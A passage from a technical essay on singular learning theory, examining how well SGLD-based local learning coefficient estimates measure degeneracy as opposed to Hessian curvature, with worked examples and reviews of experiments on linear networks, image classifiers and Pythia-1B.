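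The comparison also has a flawed ground truth, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all global minima, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient near one of them. Lau and colleagues expected the coefficient to vary little between minima in linear networks, but said they were not certain. Muta and Imaizumi's regression is a linear network with two matrices, and its coefficients at three minima were 7, 10.5 and 7. The value 10.5 occurs when the output matrix has reduced rank and the input matrix has full rank, which the random procedure can produce. At such a minimum, a perfect local estimate would be 50% above Aoyagi's value of 7.

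### A benchmark for samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, *From Global to Local*, addresses this flaw. It also uses deep linear networks, but generates parameters with different known local coefficients within the same network. It compares how well five samplers recover each of these coefficients, on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

The most accurate sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size based on the size of its recent gradients. Lau and colleagues had to set such step sizes by hand in their rescaling test.

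*From Global to Local* also explains why no existing theorem guarantees these results. Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance. In a linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N > 1 the gradient grows faster than that, and samplers like SGLD can diverge.

The quartic loss shows how sampling can diverge and why this may rarely matter close to a minimum. Without noise, a step takes w to w − 2ηnβw³, which is farther from zero than w whenever ηnβw² > 1. With nβ = 4,620 and η = 10⁻⁶, this happens only when w is above about 15, but typical samples lie within a few tenths of zero. A chain that starts at the minimum is therefore extremely unlikely to reach the unstable region. No comparable proof exists for deep networks, and the benchmark paper describes why local sampling succeeds as an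 open theoretical problem.

### Step size and chain length

In the quadratic case one can calculate the error from a finite step size. With exact gradients, each direction's contribution becomes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · 1/(1 − η(nβh + γ)/4).

The last factor exceeds 1, so large steps lead to overestimates, and the chain diverges when η(nβh + γ) reaches 4. Short chains lead to underestimates because the samples have not yet spread far enough. A direction takes roughly 2/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to settle.

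These two requirements conflict when curvatures vary widely. With n = 50,000, γ = 1 and a largest curvature of 100, a step size of 10⁻⁶ already inflates the steepest direction's contribution by 13%. At that step size, a direction with curvature 0.001 needs about 360,000 steps to settle, more than seven times the length of the longest chains in the calibration.

Chain length can therefore limit how far the samples spread more than γ does. For the largest linear networks, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Samples then spread along a flat direction with a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 1 if a restraint with γ = 1 were the only limit. Directions with curvature below about 0.014 count for less than their full value, whereas with the restraint alone this threshold would be near 0.00001. The estimates still matched the exact values, probably because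 inputs between −10 and 10 and weights of order one made most of the non-zero curvatures much larger than 0.014.

Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can indicate that the learning coefficient is greatly underestimated. To choose the step size, they calculate how often a sampler with an accept-or-reject test would accept the proposed steps, and aim for 90 to 95%. Their printed advice for rates outside this range is reversed, because a low acceptance rate indicates numerical error and calls for a smaller step, not a larger one.

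Estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for λ itself. This happens when the chain finds parameters with lower loss than the starting point, usually because training had not reached a minimum. A larger γ keeps the chain closer to the start but also suppresses the contributions of weakly curved directions. Shirodkar examined 18 checkpoints of networks trained on modular addition, and only 11 gave a positive estimate with chains that agreed. Some of the others gave negative estimates. Cullen and colleagues' estimates for grokking networks were also sensitive to the sampler's settings.

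### Does the restrained distribution give λ?

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate could be wrong, because the estimator uses a Gaussian restraint where the definition uses a ball. Lau and colleagues show that the estimator targets λ̃, the coefficient of log n in the free energy with the restraint. They conjecture that λ̃ = λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

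Keeping γ fixed as n grows is not sufficient in general, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere and the distribution therefore includes distant minima. Suppose that another minimum at distance D has the same loss and a coefficient lower by δ. The Gaussian reduces that minimum's log weight by γD²/2 nats, whatever n is, but the lower coefficient increases it by about δ log n. As n grows, the other minimum eventually has most of the weight, and λ̃ becomes its coefficient.

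The restraint γ also fails if it grows too quickly. It must stay far below nβh in quadratic directions and far below √(nβ) in quartic ones. A γ that grows slightly faster than log n meets both requirements in these examples, but this does not prove the conjecture for general losses.

In practice, a chain started at w* rarely reaches distant minima, because it takes a limited number of small steps. The estimate may therefore be local even when the restrained distribution is not. The estimate then depends on the chain length as well as on n, β and γ.

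### Tests on non-linear models

Imai tested related estimators on a non-linear model with noisy data, the mixture of two normal distributions for which λ = ¾ when the true distribution is a single normal. One estimator uses the variance of βnL_n instead of its mean, since a gamma-distributed variable with mean λ also has variance λ. Over 1,000 simulated data sets of each size, the average estimate fell from 0.835 at n = 50 to 0.764 at n = 1,000, which reduced the bias from 0.085 to 0.014. The standard deviation between data sets was 0.138 at n = 50 and 0.139 at n = 1,000, although under the 1/√(log n) rule it should have fallen by a quarter.

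An earlier estimator by Watanabe compares average losses at two temperatures. It averaged 0.777 at n = 1,000 when the two temperatures were sampled in separate runs, with one inverse temperature twice the other. A version that takes less computation, by reweighting the samples from a single run, averaged 1.026, which is 37% too high.

These results show that sampling can recover the learning coefficient of a singular non-linear model. But the mixture has only three parameters, and Imai sampled the whole posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is more accurate than SGLD. The results do not show whether a short chain near one minimum of a large network gives the local coefficient.

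Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with a full-gradient sampler that includes an accept-or-reject test. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers, the two samplers' estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which is good evidence that small batches do not distort the estimate in that network. But both samplers used the same γ, temperature and step size, so an error in the restrained distribution would affect both equally.

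Muta and Imaizumi tested their rank inequality on small GELU and ReLU networks, at five points in parameter space where the network's output is zero. In a quadratic basin, the formula above makes twice the estimate smaller than the Hessian rank for any positive γ. With their settings of n = 1,024 and γ = 1, a direction with a curvature of about 0.007 counts half as much as a sharply curved one. The estimator would therefore roughly count the large Hessian eigenvalues even if the basin had no higher-order structure, so the GELU results only weakly support the theorem.

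The ReLU results did not clearly support the theorem, which requires an analytic loss. At some of the tested parameters, hidden units have zero input weights, which puts them at the kink of the ReLU. The loss may not have second derivatives there, so the poor agreement may come from a problem with the Hessian rather than an error in the LLC estimate. Without an exact value of λ for these networks, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

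Deep linear networks are less degenerate than some other models, so accurate estimates for them do not show that the estimator can measure stronger degeneracy. Trained networks also have eigenvalues that decay gradually towards zero, which makes the estimate more sensitive to γ and chain length than in a network with a clear gap between flat and curved directions. Lau and colleagues based their tuning advice largely on linear networks, and acknowledge that they cannot calibrate their estimates for an image classifier because its true coefficient is unknown.

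The tanh network described earlier, with 100 redundant hidden units, would be a harder test because its λ of 5 is far below half the codimension of its set of minima. An accurate estimate of this λ would be evidence that the sampler measures higher-order degeneracy in a non-linear network.

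## Measurements of both quantities on trained networks

Researchers don't have exact coefficients for networks trained on images or text, so they can only compare LLC estimates between networks or between stages of training. Such a comparison supports the degeneracy-based account only if researchers also measure the curvature of the same networks and the two measures disagree.

### LLC estimates without a curvature measure

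Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. Momentum, in the last row, is the fraction of the previous step that the optimizer carries into the next.

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Training steps |
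|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached zero training loss, so these differences could not have shown up there. The learning rate and batch size experiments gave similar results when repeated with a momentum of 0.9. Adding a penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate, even though the sampler used the loss without the penalty.

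Lau and colleagues did not measure curvature in these experiments, and the curvature-based account predicts the same pattern, so the results aren't evidence for λ over the Hessian. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues had already found sharper solutions with large batches, and a high learning rate keeps gradient descent from settling at sharp minima.

The sampler's settings add to the ambiguity. The chains had at most 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so samples spread along a flat direction with a standard deviation of only about 0.024. For a quadratic loss and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ignoring minibatch noise, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 93% of its full value of ½, one of curvature 0.26 contributes 50%, and one of curvature 0.01 contributes less than 3%. Among weakly curved directions, the contribution is roughly proportional to curvature, as it is in the Hessian's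 trace. A lower estimate could therefore mean that the data constrain fewer directions, or only that many directions have become less curved.

Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that minimizes a local free energy instead of the loss alone. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 80 times with each optimizer. The estimated learning coefficients were around 1,000 for both optimizers, with lower values for entropy-SGD. This is a useful check on the estimator, because entropy-SGD minimizes the same restrained free energy from which the estimator is derived. But its inventors designed it to find wide valleys, so a flatness measure should also be lower for entropy-SGD.

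Similar limits apply to much of the work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Lau and colleagues cite a study by Hoogland and colleagues in which the LLC estimate helped detect when transformers acquired in-context learning, the ability to use information given earlier in the text. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reviews later work. Researchers have used a version of the estimate restricted to some of the weights to distinguish the roles of attention heads. They have also applied LLC estimates to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Ji and colleagues object that nobody had separated the estimate from the Fisher information at this scale. A jump in the estimate during training can mark a new stage of learning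 without showing whether degeneracy or curvature caused it.

### The estimate and the trace over training

In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities after every pass through the training data. They compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and so takes relatively larger steps in directions of low curvature. They trained small fully connected and convolutional classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

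Natural gradient descent gave higher LLC estimates than SGD over a range of network sizes. It also gave a higher Hessian trace, so SGD found the simpler solution by both measures. However, the LLC estimates for both optimizers levelled off during training, while the trace kept falling.

A quadratic basin can produce this divergence without higher-order terms, because the estimate barely changes with the curvature of a firmly constrained direction. With 60,000 examples and a restraint of γ = 100, reducing one direction's curvature from 20 to 5 lowers the trace by 15 and the estimate by about 0.001. So a falling trace and a steady estimate may mean only that the steep directions became less steep while their number stayed the same.

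Two further experiments suggest that the optimizer caused the higher estimates. Natural gradient descent needs a smoothing constant to keep the Fisher matrix invertible, and with a very large constant it becomes SGD. Saghir and colleagues found that the estimate rose as they reduced the smoothing. They also trained a network with SGD until its estimate stabilized, then made two copies and switched one to natural gradient descent. The estimate often rose in the switched copy and stayed steady or rose more slowly in the other. In some runs the switch had little effect until they raised the learning rate. When they raised SGD's learning rate a hundredfold, the loss fell sharply but the estimate did not increase.

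These experiments show that the choice of optimizer affects the LLC estimate. They don't show that the estimate measures something the trace doesn't, because the paper doesn't report the trace for them. The paper also gives the inverse temperature β as log n, the reciprocal of the standard value, which makes the size of its estimates hard to interpret. Its conclusions concern complexity, and it doesn't test whether solutions with lower estimates generalize better.

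In Cullen and colleagues' grokking networks, by contrast, the estimate fell late in training while the trace rose. So neither measure can be a fixed function of the other across training runs, and the direction in which they diverge depends on the task and the training method.

### How much of the estimate is curvature

Shirodkar trained one-block transformers on addition modulo 113 with seven optimizers and compared LLC estimates with the formula for quadratic basins. Each value in the table is a median over three seeds. The sampler varied only one set of weights at a time, either attention or feed-forward (MLP). The curvature statistic is the formula's value for the same weights, computed from an approximate Fisher matrix.

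| Optimizer | MLP: LLC estimate | MLP: curvature statistic | Attention: LLC estimate | Attention: curvature statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 65 | 624 | 191 |
| Muon | 17 | 9 | 175 | 22 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 6 | 146 | 14 |
| AdamW | 23 | 20 | 352 | 140 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 55 | 12 | 634 | 198 |
| Gauge-fixed Muon | 66 | 49 | 207 | 122 |
| Gauge-fixed Adam | 0.4 | 0.0 | 230 | 258 |

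Muon and AdamW are optimizers that rescale the gradient, and the gauge-fixed versions also account for symmetries in the weights. Shirodkar found a degenerate direction of order 3, along which the loss grows as the sixth power of distance, with both SGD and AdamW. Yet the MLP estimate was 756 for SGD and 23 for AdamW.

These results are consistent because the order describes a single direction and the estimate covers the whole block. If every contributing direction were quadratic and fully constrained, an estimate of 756 would correspond to about 1,500 directions and 23 to about 46. Shirodkar attributes the difference to weight decay, which compressed the AdamW network and was absent from the SGD run. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the optimizer.

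The curvature statistic is also higher for SGD than for AdamW, but only by a factor of three. Some of the remaining difference could come from higher-order terms, the approximation of the Fisher matrix, or a mismatch between the statistic's damping constant and the sampler's restraint. Shirodkar did not separate these causes.

The rankings agree much better than the values, but the rank correlations depend heavily on gauge-fixed Adam, whose MLP had stopped receiving any information about the input. That MLP has the lowest value by both measures. Leaving out gauge-fixed Adam lowers the MLP correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and makes the two attention rankings identical. Seven optimizers are too few to establish how strong the relationship is in general.

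All of these networks solved the task, with validation accuracy between 98 and 100%, even though their MLP estimates ranged from 0.4 to 756. Networks can therefore generalize almost equally well with very different estimates for the same block. This result does not rule out a link between the estimate and generalization on harder tasks.

Another of Shirodkar's results casts doubt on the accuracy of such estimates. For one modular-addition network, the estimate was 117 for the whole network and 147 for a single MLP block. In a quadratic basin sampled with the same settings, a block cannot have a higher value than the network that contains it. The two estimates may have used different sampler settings, but either way the inconsistency is a reason for caution when comparing estimates across different sets of weights.

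Ji and colleagues separated the quadratic part of the estimate from the rest. They used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 publicly available training checkpoints. They varied the weights of one component at a time, covering its 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, which the fully trained model does in 59.5% of cases.

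The loss they used was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this loss, and its Hessian there is the Fisher information matrix. They restricted the alterations to a region where predictions hardly changed, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Within this region, they compared the estimates based on the true loss and on its quadratic approximation.

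With each weight measured relative to the typical weight in its matrix and the ratio nβ/γ set to 10,000, terms beyond the quadratic changed the LLC estimate by a median of 0.032%, and by less than 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. At this setting, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the Fisher spectrum. The test can still miss a degenerate direction that is too flat to raise the loss noticeably within the region the estimate covers, so it does not show that the exact λ equals half the Hessian's rank.

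The estimate is proportional to the trace at low ratios (here below about 10) and becomes closer to a count of constrained directions at higher ratios, as the formula for quadratic basins predicts. At a ratio of 1,000, a typical component's estimate is 58% of the value that proportionality would give, and at a ratio of a million it is 4%.

As the ratio rises from 10,000 to a million, the estimate increases roughly fifteenfold and the count of constrained directions never levels off. The eigenvalues decay gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so there is no single count to estimate over this range.

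Most earlier estimates for large networks came from SGLD chains that could leave this region. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings such chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the chains were restrained enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the restraint.

The estimates from these wider-ranging chains contained information beyond curvature. With the Fisher trace controlled for, they had a correlation of 0.50 with a coefficient that measures the average fourth-order growth of the loss. They also tracked the development of a useful internal variable, the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the measures taken close to the trained weights tracked it. So SGLD estimates may reflect a real stage of learning that local curvature doesn't.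 But the exact λ is also a local quantity, defined in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, so these correlations don't directly support it.

### Trace and count inside a language model

Ji and colleagues also tested which measure follows a component's role in the computation. They assessed this role independently by ablation, setting a component's output weights to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Such interventions identified 26 components that carry out most of the bracket matching. They then correlated changes in each geometric measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablation, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

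| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (nβ/γ = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when its output is scaled up or down | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace correlates with a component's own ablation effect hardly more strongly than with the median effect across the model, so most of that correlation reflects a trend that all components share. The count of constrained directions is more specific to the component, which supports the idea that it contains information the trace does not.

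For the 26 bracket-matching components, however, the count barely correlates with ablation effects. The correlation is 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other 118 components. The trace has a correlation of 0.56 for the bracket-matching components and 0.49 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that the bracket-matching components become more important by having a larger effect along directions that the data already constrain. A larger effect increases the trace but not the count.

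The best measure in the table is also a form of curvature, the second derivative of the loss along the direction that scales the component's whole output up or down. Once this measure is controlled for, the Fisher trace has almost no remaining association with ablation. The measure does well partly by construction, because ablation also scales the output, to zero.

The component's trace fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training, then rose near the end. Ji and colleagues attributed the rise to changes in earlier parts of the network, which alter the component's input. They found that changes in the component's own weights tended to lower the trace. A change in the curvature of a set of weights is therefore not always evidence that those weights have learned something.

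These results come from one model and one synthetic task, and they concern causal roles, not generalization. The correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects at the final checkpoint was 0.64 on the synthetic strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

Cheng and colleagues recently tested how well sharpness predicts generalization when combined with a measure of complexity. They trained many networks of each type with different settings and kept those with low training loss. They then compared pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. If the two measures were unrelated to generalization, this would happen in about half the pairs.

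None of the four complexity measures is the LLC. The first is the parameter norm, or overall size of the weights, and the second is the function norm, the size of the network's outputs on a fixed data set. Of the other two, one combines the weights along paths through the network, and the other multiplies the largest stretching factors of its layers. The table gives error rates for the first two. Most of these networks lack batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. The finite-step version of the trace is the average rise in loss, divided by (1/2)², when each weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of half its size.

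| Networks | Complexity measure | Errors with Hessian trace | Errors with finite-step trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | Parameter norm | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | Function norm | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | Parameter norm | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | Function norm | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Four architectures together | Parameter norm | 65.6% | 29.9% |
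| Four architectures together | Function norm | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | Function norm | 27.7% | 31.3% |

With the parameter norm, the Hessian trace did no better than chance on ResNet18 and worse than chance on VGG13, while the finite-step version was nearly always right. The top eigenvalue gave similar results. On VGG13, its Hessian version had an error rate of 59.0%, compared with 5.6% for the finite-step version.

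The function norm works well with either version, which suggests that much of the predictive power comes from the norm itself. This may be because a network with larger outputs is more confident, and confident wrong answers add more to the test loss. Two networks with the same test accuracy can then have different gaps just because their outputs differ in size. The WideResNet networks trained on CIFAR-100, in the last row, are the only case where no pair of measures predicted the gap well.

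These results weaken the case for the Hessian at the trained weights, but they leave open whether λ would do better. The finite-step trace averages the actual rise in loss around the trained weights, as the LLC estimator does, but its success does not clearly support the degeneracy-based account. Both the Hessian and the exact λ describe the limit of small displacements, whereas noise of half a weight's size is large. As in Pythia-1B, the extra information seems to come from a wide neighbourhood of the solution.

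### Separating the two measures

LLC estimates and curvature usually move together when researchers change the optimizer. Natural gradient descent raised both in Saghir and colleagues' classifiers, and the estimates in Shirodkar's transformers were rank-correlated with a curvature statistic. The clearest disagreements are between the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace, and they occur late in training or in the Pythia-1B components that match brackets. These disagreements are evidence against using the trace alone, but they do not show that the learning coefficient contains information beyond the full Hessian spectrum, because a quadratic loss can also produce them.

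None of these experiments varied one measure while holding the other fixed. Lau and colleagues came closest with their rescaling test. Their LLC estimate stayed constant under a change that should alter the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue, but they did not measure either. Measuring them would still not have tested a link to generalization, because rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged.

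A more informative experiment would compare networks with similar Hessian spectra but different LLC estimates, and test whether their test losses differ in the predicted direction. A simpler one would add the LLC estimate to Cheng and colleagues' list of measures, then use the same networks and the same test of pairwise rankings to check whether it predicts the generalization gap better than finite-step sharpness does.

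## Finite data, finite tolerance and nearly flat directions

The learning coefficient is a limit as the tolerance ε goes to 0 or the number of examples n goes to infinity, but real networks learn from a fixed amount of data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse calls the infinite-data limit fairly uninteresting, because classical learning theory already explains why networks generalize there. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct for large enough n, but argues that the required n could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

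### A minimum that is almost degenerate

Exact zeros in a Hessian usually have an exact cause, such as the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks or an input that never varies. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels in a set of handwritten digits are never used, so the weights attached to them have no effect. Most of the other small eigenvalues are close to zero but not equal to it, as in Pythia-1B, where they decay gradually.

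According to the forum post, this is a serious problem for λ, because almost any small change to a loss removes its degeneracy. A real network's λ should then be the same as for a non-degenerate minimum, apart from the effect of exact symmetries.

A one-parameter loss shows both the problem and the usual reply. Let

K(w) = w⁴ + δw², with δ = 0.001.

The second derivative at zero is 2δ = 0.002, so the minimum is non-degenerate and λ is ½, whereas w⁴ alone has λ = ¼. Solving K = ε gives the boundary of the low-loss interval,

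w² = ½(√(δ² + 4ε) − δ),

and V(ε) is twice the positive root w. The two terms of K are equal at w² = δ, where K = 2δ² = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Well above this tolerance, V is close to 2ε^(1/4). Well below it, V is close to 2√(ε/δ).

The exponent at a given tolerance is the slope of the volume on a log-log plot,

λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε.

In this example it equals (w² + δ)/(4w² + 2δ), with w at the boundary.

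| Tolerance ε | Volume V(ε) | Exponent λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.631 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.195 | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0497 | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00629 | 0.495 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000632 | 0.500 |

With 50,000 examples, the tolerance 1/n is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the exponent is 0.28. The quadratic term is the larger one only when n exceeds 500,000. At ordinary sample sizes, this minimum therefore behaves as if it were degenerate, although it formally isn't.

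Volume at a fixed tolerance is also much less sensitive to small changes in the loss than λ is. If two losses K and K′ never differ by more than η, every parameter with K ≤ ε has K′ ≤ ε + η, and so

V′(ε − η) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V′(ε + η).

A tiny change in the loss can double λ, but it can't noticeably change the volumes at tolerances far above η if those volumes vary smoothly with the tolerance. A commenter on Skalse's post argues similarly that realistic networks have enough data to reveal approximate singularities. On this view, degeneracy is still useful in practice if we replace λ with λ(ε), which depends on the tolerance.

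### What a sampler measures

The LLC estimate is also a finite-scale quantity. Write N for nβ, the effective sample size, and leave out the restraint and the sampling noise. With Z(N) = ∫ exp(−NK) dw, the estimate is N times the average of K, which is the same as −d log Z/d log N. The earlier formula Z(N) = ∫ e^(−t) V(t/N) dt then gives

estimate = ∫ e^(−t) V(t/N) λ(t/N) dt / ∫ e^(−t) V(t/N) dt.

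The estimate is therefore a weighted average of λ(ε) over a range of tolerances. For the loss above, the estimate is 0.26 at n = 50,000, about half the exact coefficient, and it reaches 0.49 only when n is above a billion.

If V(ε) follows a power law, the weighting peaks at t = λ, so the estimate mainly reflects tolerances near λ/N. With λ = 1,000 and N = 4,620, that is about 0.2 nats, which is not a small change in loss for an image classifier. In a network with many parameters, the samples can therefore have a much higher loss than the trained weights even if each direction contributes little.

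*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for language models. It bounds the difference between the LLC estimates for the full loss and for a simplified loss that leaves out some of the patterns in the data. The bound is proportional to the inverse temperature β, so a sampler with a small β may miss the finer patterns. Raising β increases the resolution at which the sampler measures the loss.

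An estimate is easiest to interpret as a learning coefficient if it stays the same over a wide range of β. In the example, λ(ε) stays within 5% of ¼ from ε = 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², so it is reasonable to call ¼ an approximate coefficient. Without such a plateau, the estimate depends on the chosen scale.

### Spectra without a gap

If the spectrum decays gradually, the LLC estimate does not plateau as N grows. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvatures h_i = i^(−p) for some p > 1, and the sampler uses a restraint of strength γ. A direction contributes at least half its full value to the estimate if h_i is at least γ/N. There are about (N/γ)^(1/p) such directions, so the estimate grows as a power of N for as long as the spectrum continues to decay this way. The complexity term of the free energy then also grows as a power of N, rather than as log N.

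Ji and colleagues found something close to this in Pythia-1B, where the estimate rose about fifteenfold when N/γ rose a hundredfold. In the power-law model, that corresponds to p of about 1.7. A fixed network would still have an exact λ, but that λ would describe the free energy only once there were enough data to resolve the smallest curvatures.

The forum post gives a related example, in which a linear network learns to factor a matrix into two smaller matrices. Singular learning theory makes a non-trivial prediction if some of the target matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, are exactly zero. The theory also requires n to be much larger than the inverse square of the smallest non-zero singular value.

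The post reports that most singular values of real weight matrices roughly follow s_i = i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 500th and 501st values differ by only 0.08%, and both have an inverse square of about 144. Keeping the 500th value while treating the 501st as zero would require n to be both far above and far below 144, in units where the largest singular value is 1. The post claims that the resulting prediction has even the wrong power law for the free energy, but it omits most of the calculation.

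Its other example is a mean-field analysis of networks that learn modular addition. The analysis treats each hidden unit's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. According to the post, experiments confirmed the predictions, and the leading term of the free energy comes from this distribution rather than from a basin around a singularity. The post adds that the term's coefficient is irrational, whereas λ must be rational. This difference is only theoretical, because no measurement can distinguish a rational number from an irrational one. The stronger argument is that the mean-field calculation predicts the coefficient's value without using a singularity.

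In small models, the limit can be relevant at much smaller sample sizes. In Imai's three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions, the average estimate was within 2% of λ at n = 1,000. The post also concedes that many complex systems behave well long before worst-case theory guarantees it, and describes much of the experimental work with LLC estimates as very good. Its author would call these results thermodynamic measurements because they do not depend on the network being near the singular limit.

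### When the constant outweighs the exponent

Even if λ is known exactly, λ log n is the main complexity term only if n is large enough relative to the terms that the theory leaves out. At a non-degenerate minimum, these include ½ Σ log h_i. Halving a million curvatures lowers the free energy by

½ × 1,000,000 × log 2 ≈ 347,000 nats.

At n = 50,000, lowering λ by 10,000 lowers the free energy by

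10,000 × log 50,000 ≈ 108,000 nats.

If one minimum has the advantage in λ, another has the advantage in curvature, and they are otherwise equal, the one with lower curvature has the larger share of the posterior until log n exceeds 34.7, which requires about 10¹⁵ examples. The same kind of crossover occurred in the two-parameter basins compared earlier.

In general, the two advantages are equal when

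log n = (difference in the constant term)/(difference in λ).

This is why the required n can be exponential in the number of parameters d. If the difference in the constant grows in proportion to d while the difference in λ stays fixed, log n must also grow in proportion to d. But if both differences grow in proportion to d, the crossover stays at the same n. So whether n can be large enough for the limit to apply depends on how the two minima differ, as well as on the size of the network.

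The numbers in the example are also extreme for a small classification task. With ten classes, guessing gives a loss of 2.3 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats for 50,000 images, so no improvement in fit over guessing could offset a volume penalty of 347,000 nats. Dividing both advantages by ten makes the example more realistic and leaves the crossover unchanged.

The constant and the exponent are not independent measurements, because integrating the definition of λ(ε) gives

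log V(ε) = log V(ε₀) − ∫ λ(ε′) dε′/ε′,

with the integral running from ε up to a larger tolerance ε₀. The volume at one tolerance therefore depends on the exponents at all larger tolerances. In the example with δ = 0.001, V(ε) eventually follows cε^(1/2) with c = 2/√δ ≈ 63. This constant is large because the volume shrank only as ε^(1/4) at the larger tolerances. An account based only on the limiting exponent ignores this, while an account based only on the determinant misses how the volume changed before the quadratic approximation became accurate.

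Nearly flat directions also make the constant term hard to measure, because a tenfold error in one small eigenvalue changes ½ log det H by 1.15 nats, however small the eigenvalue is. Adding a fixed amount to every eigenvalue, as *Hessian and Basin volume* proposes, works well only if that amount is much larger than the resolution of the spectrum estimate. The result then depends on the amount added wherever the true eigenvalues are smaller than it.

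### Which assumptions can be relaxed

Watanabe's theorems assume that the loss is analytic, and smoothness alone is not enough. For example, the loss K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0, has derivatives of every order, but the interval where K ≤ ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε.

ReLU networks violate the assumption less severely. For each input, their output is a polynomial in the weights within any region where the same units stay active, which suggests that the volume can be analysed region by region. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) covers learning coefficients for three-layer ReLU networks as well as deep linear ones, so exact theory is not limited to smooth activations. Sampling experiments on ReLU networks have had mixed results.

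Skalse is concerned about combining an analytic approximation of ReLU with infinite data, where even a tiny difference between the two losses can matter. He accepts the analyticity assumption on its own, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU. The inequality for V and V′ supports both points, since it guarantees that the approximation preserves volumes at tolerances well above its error, but not as the tolerance goes to zero.

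The theorems also assume the earlier condition on log-likelihood ratios, which *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) calls relatively finite variance. *Math for AI safety* describes this condition as mild, but it can fail when the model is not regular and does not contain the true distribution, which may be the case for a network trained on real data.

The theory can fail even for a simple model. Suppose the data are points in the plane from a normal distribution centred at the origin, and the model allows only normal distributions centred on the unit circle. By symmetry, every parameter has the same population loss. But the sample mean is never exactly at the origin, so some points on the circle fit the sample better than others, and the differences in total log-likelihood grow as √n. At n = 10,000 they are typically more than 100 nats. The theory would give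 λ = 0 and a bounded remainder, because K is zero everywhere.

Another assumption is that w* is a minimum of the population loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* suggests that this is probably not typical of trained networks and is particularly unlikely for language models. One can avoid the assumption by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained network's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did. The resulting coefficient measures how precisely one must specify the weights to reproduce the network's behaviour, rather than to keep the loss low.

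The last assumption is that the model stays fixed as n grows. In practice, people often use larger networks when they have more data, and a remainder that is bounded for each fixed network can still grow with network size. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept the determinant when they let d grow in proportion to n.

Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the LLC estimator, replied to Skalse by listing open questions, including whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice and whether relatively finite variance holds in the settings of interest. He thinks that, if these questions have satisfactory answers, singular learning theory is close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all.

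### How learning capacity changes with n

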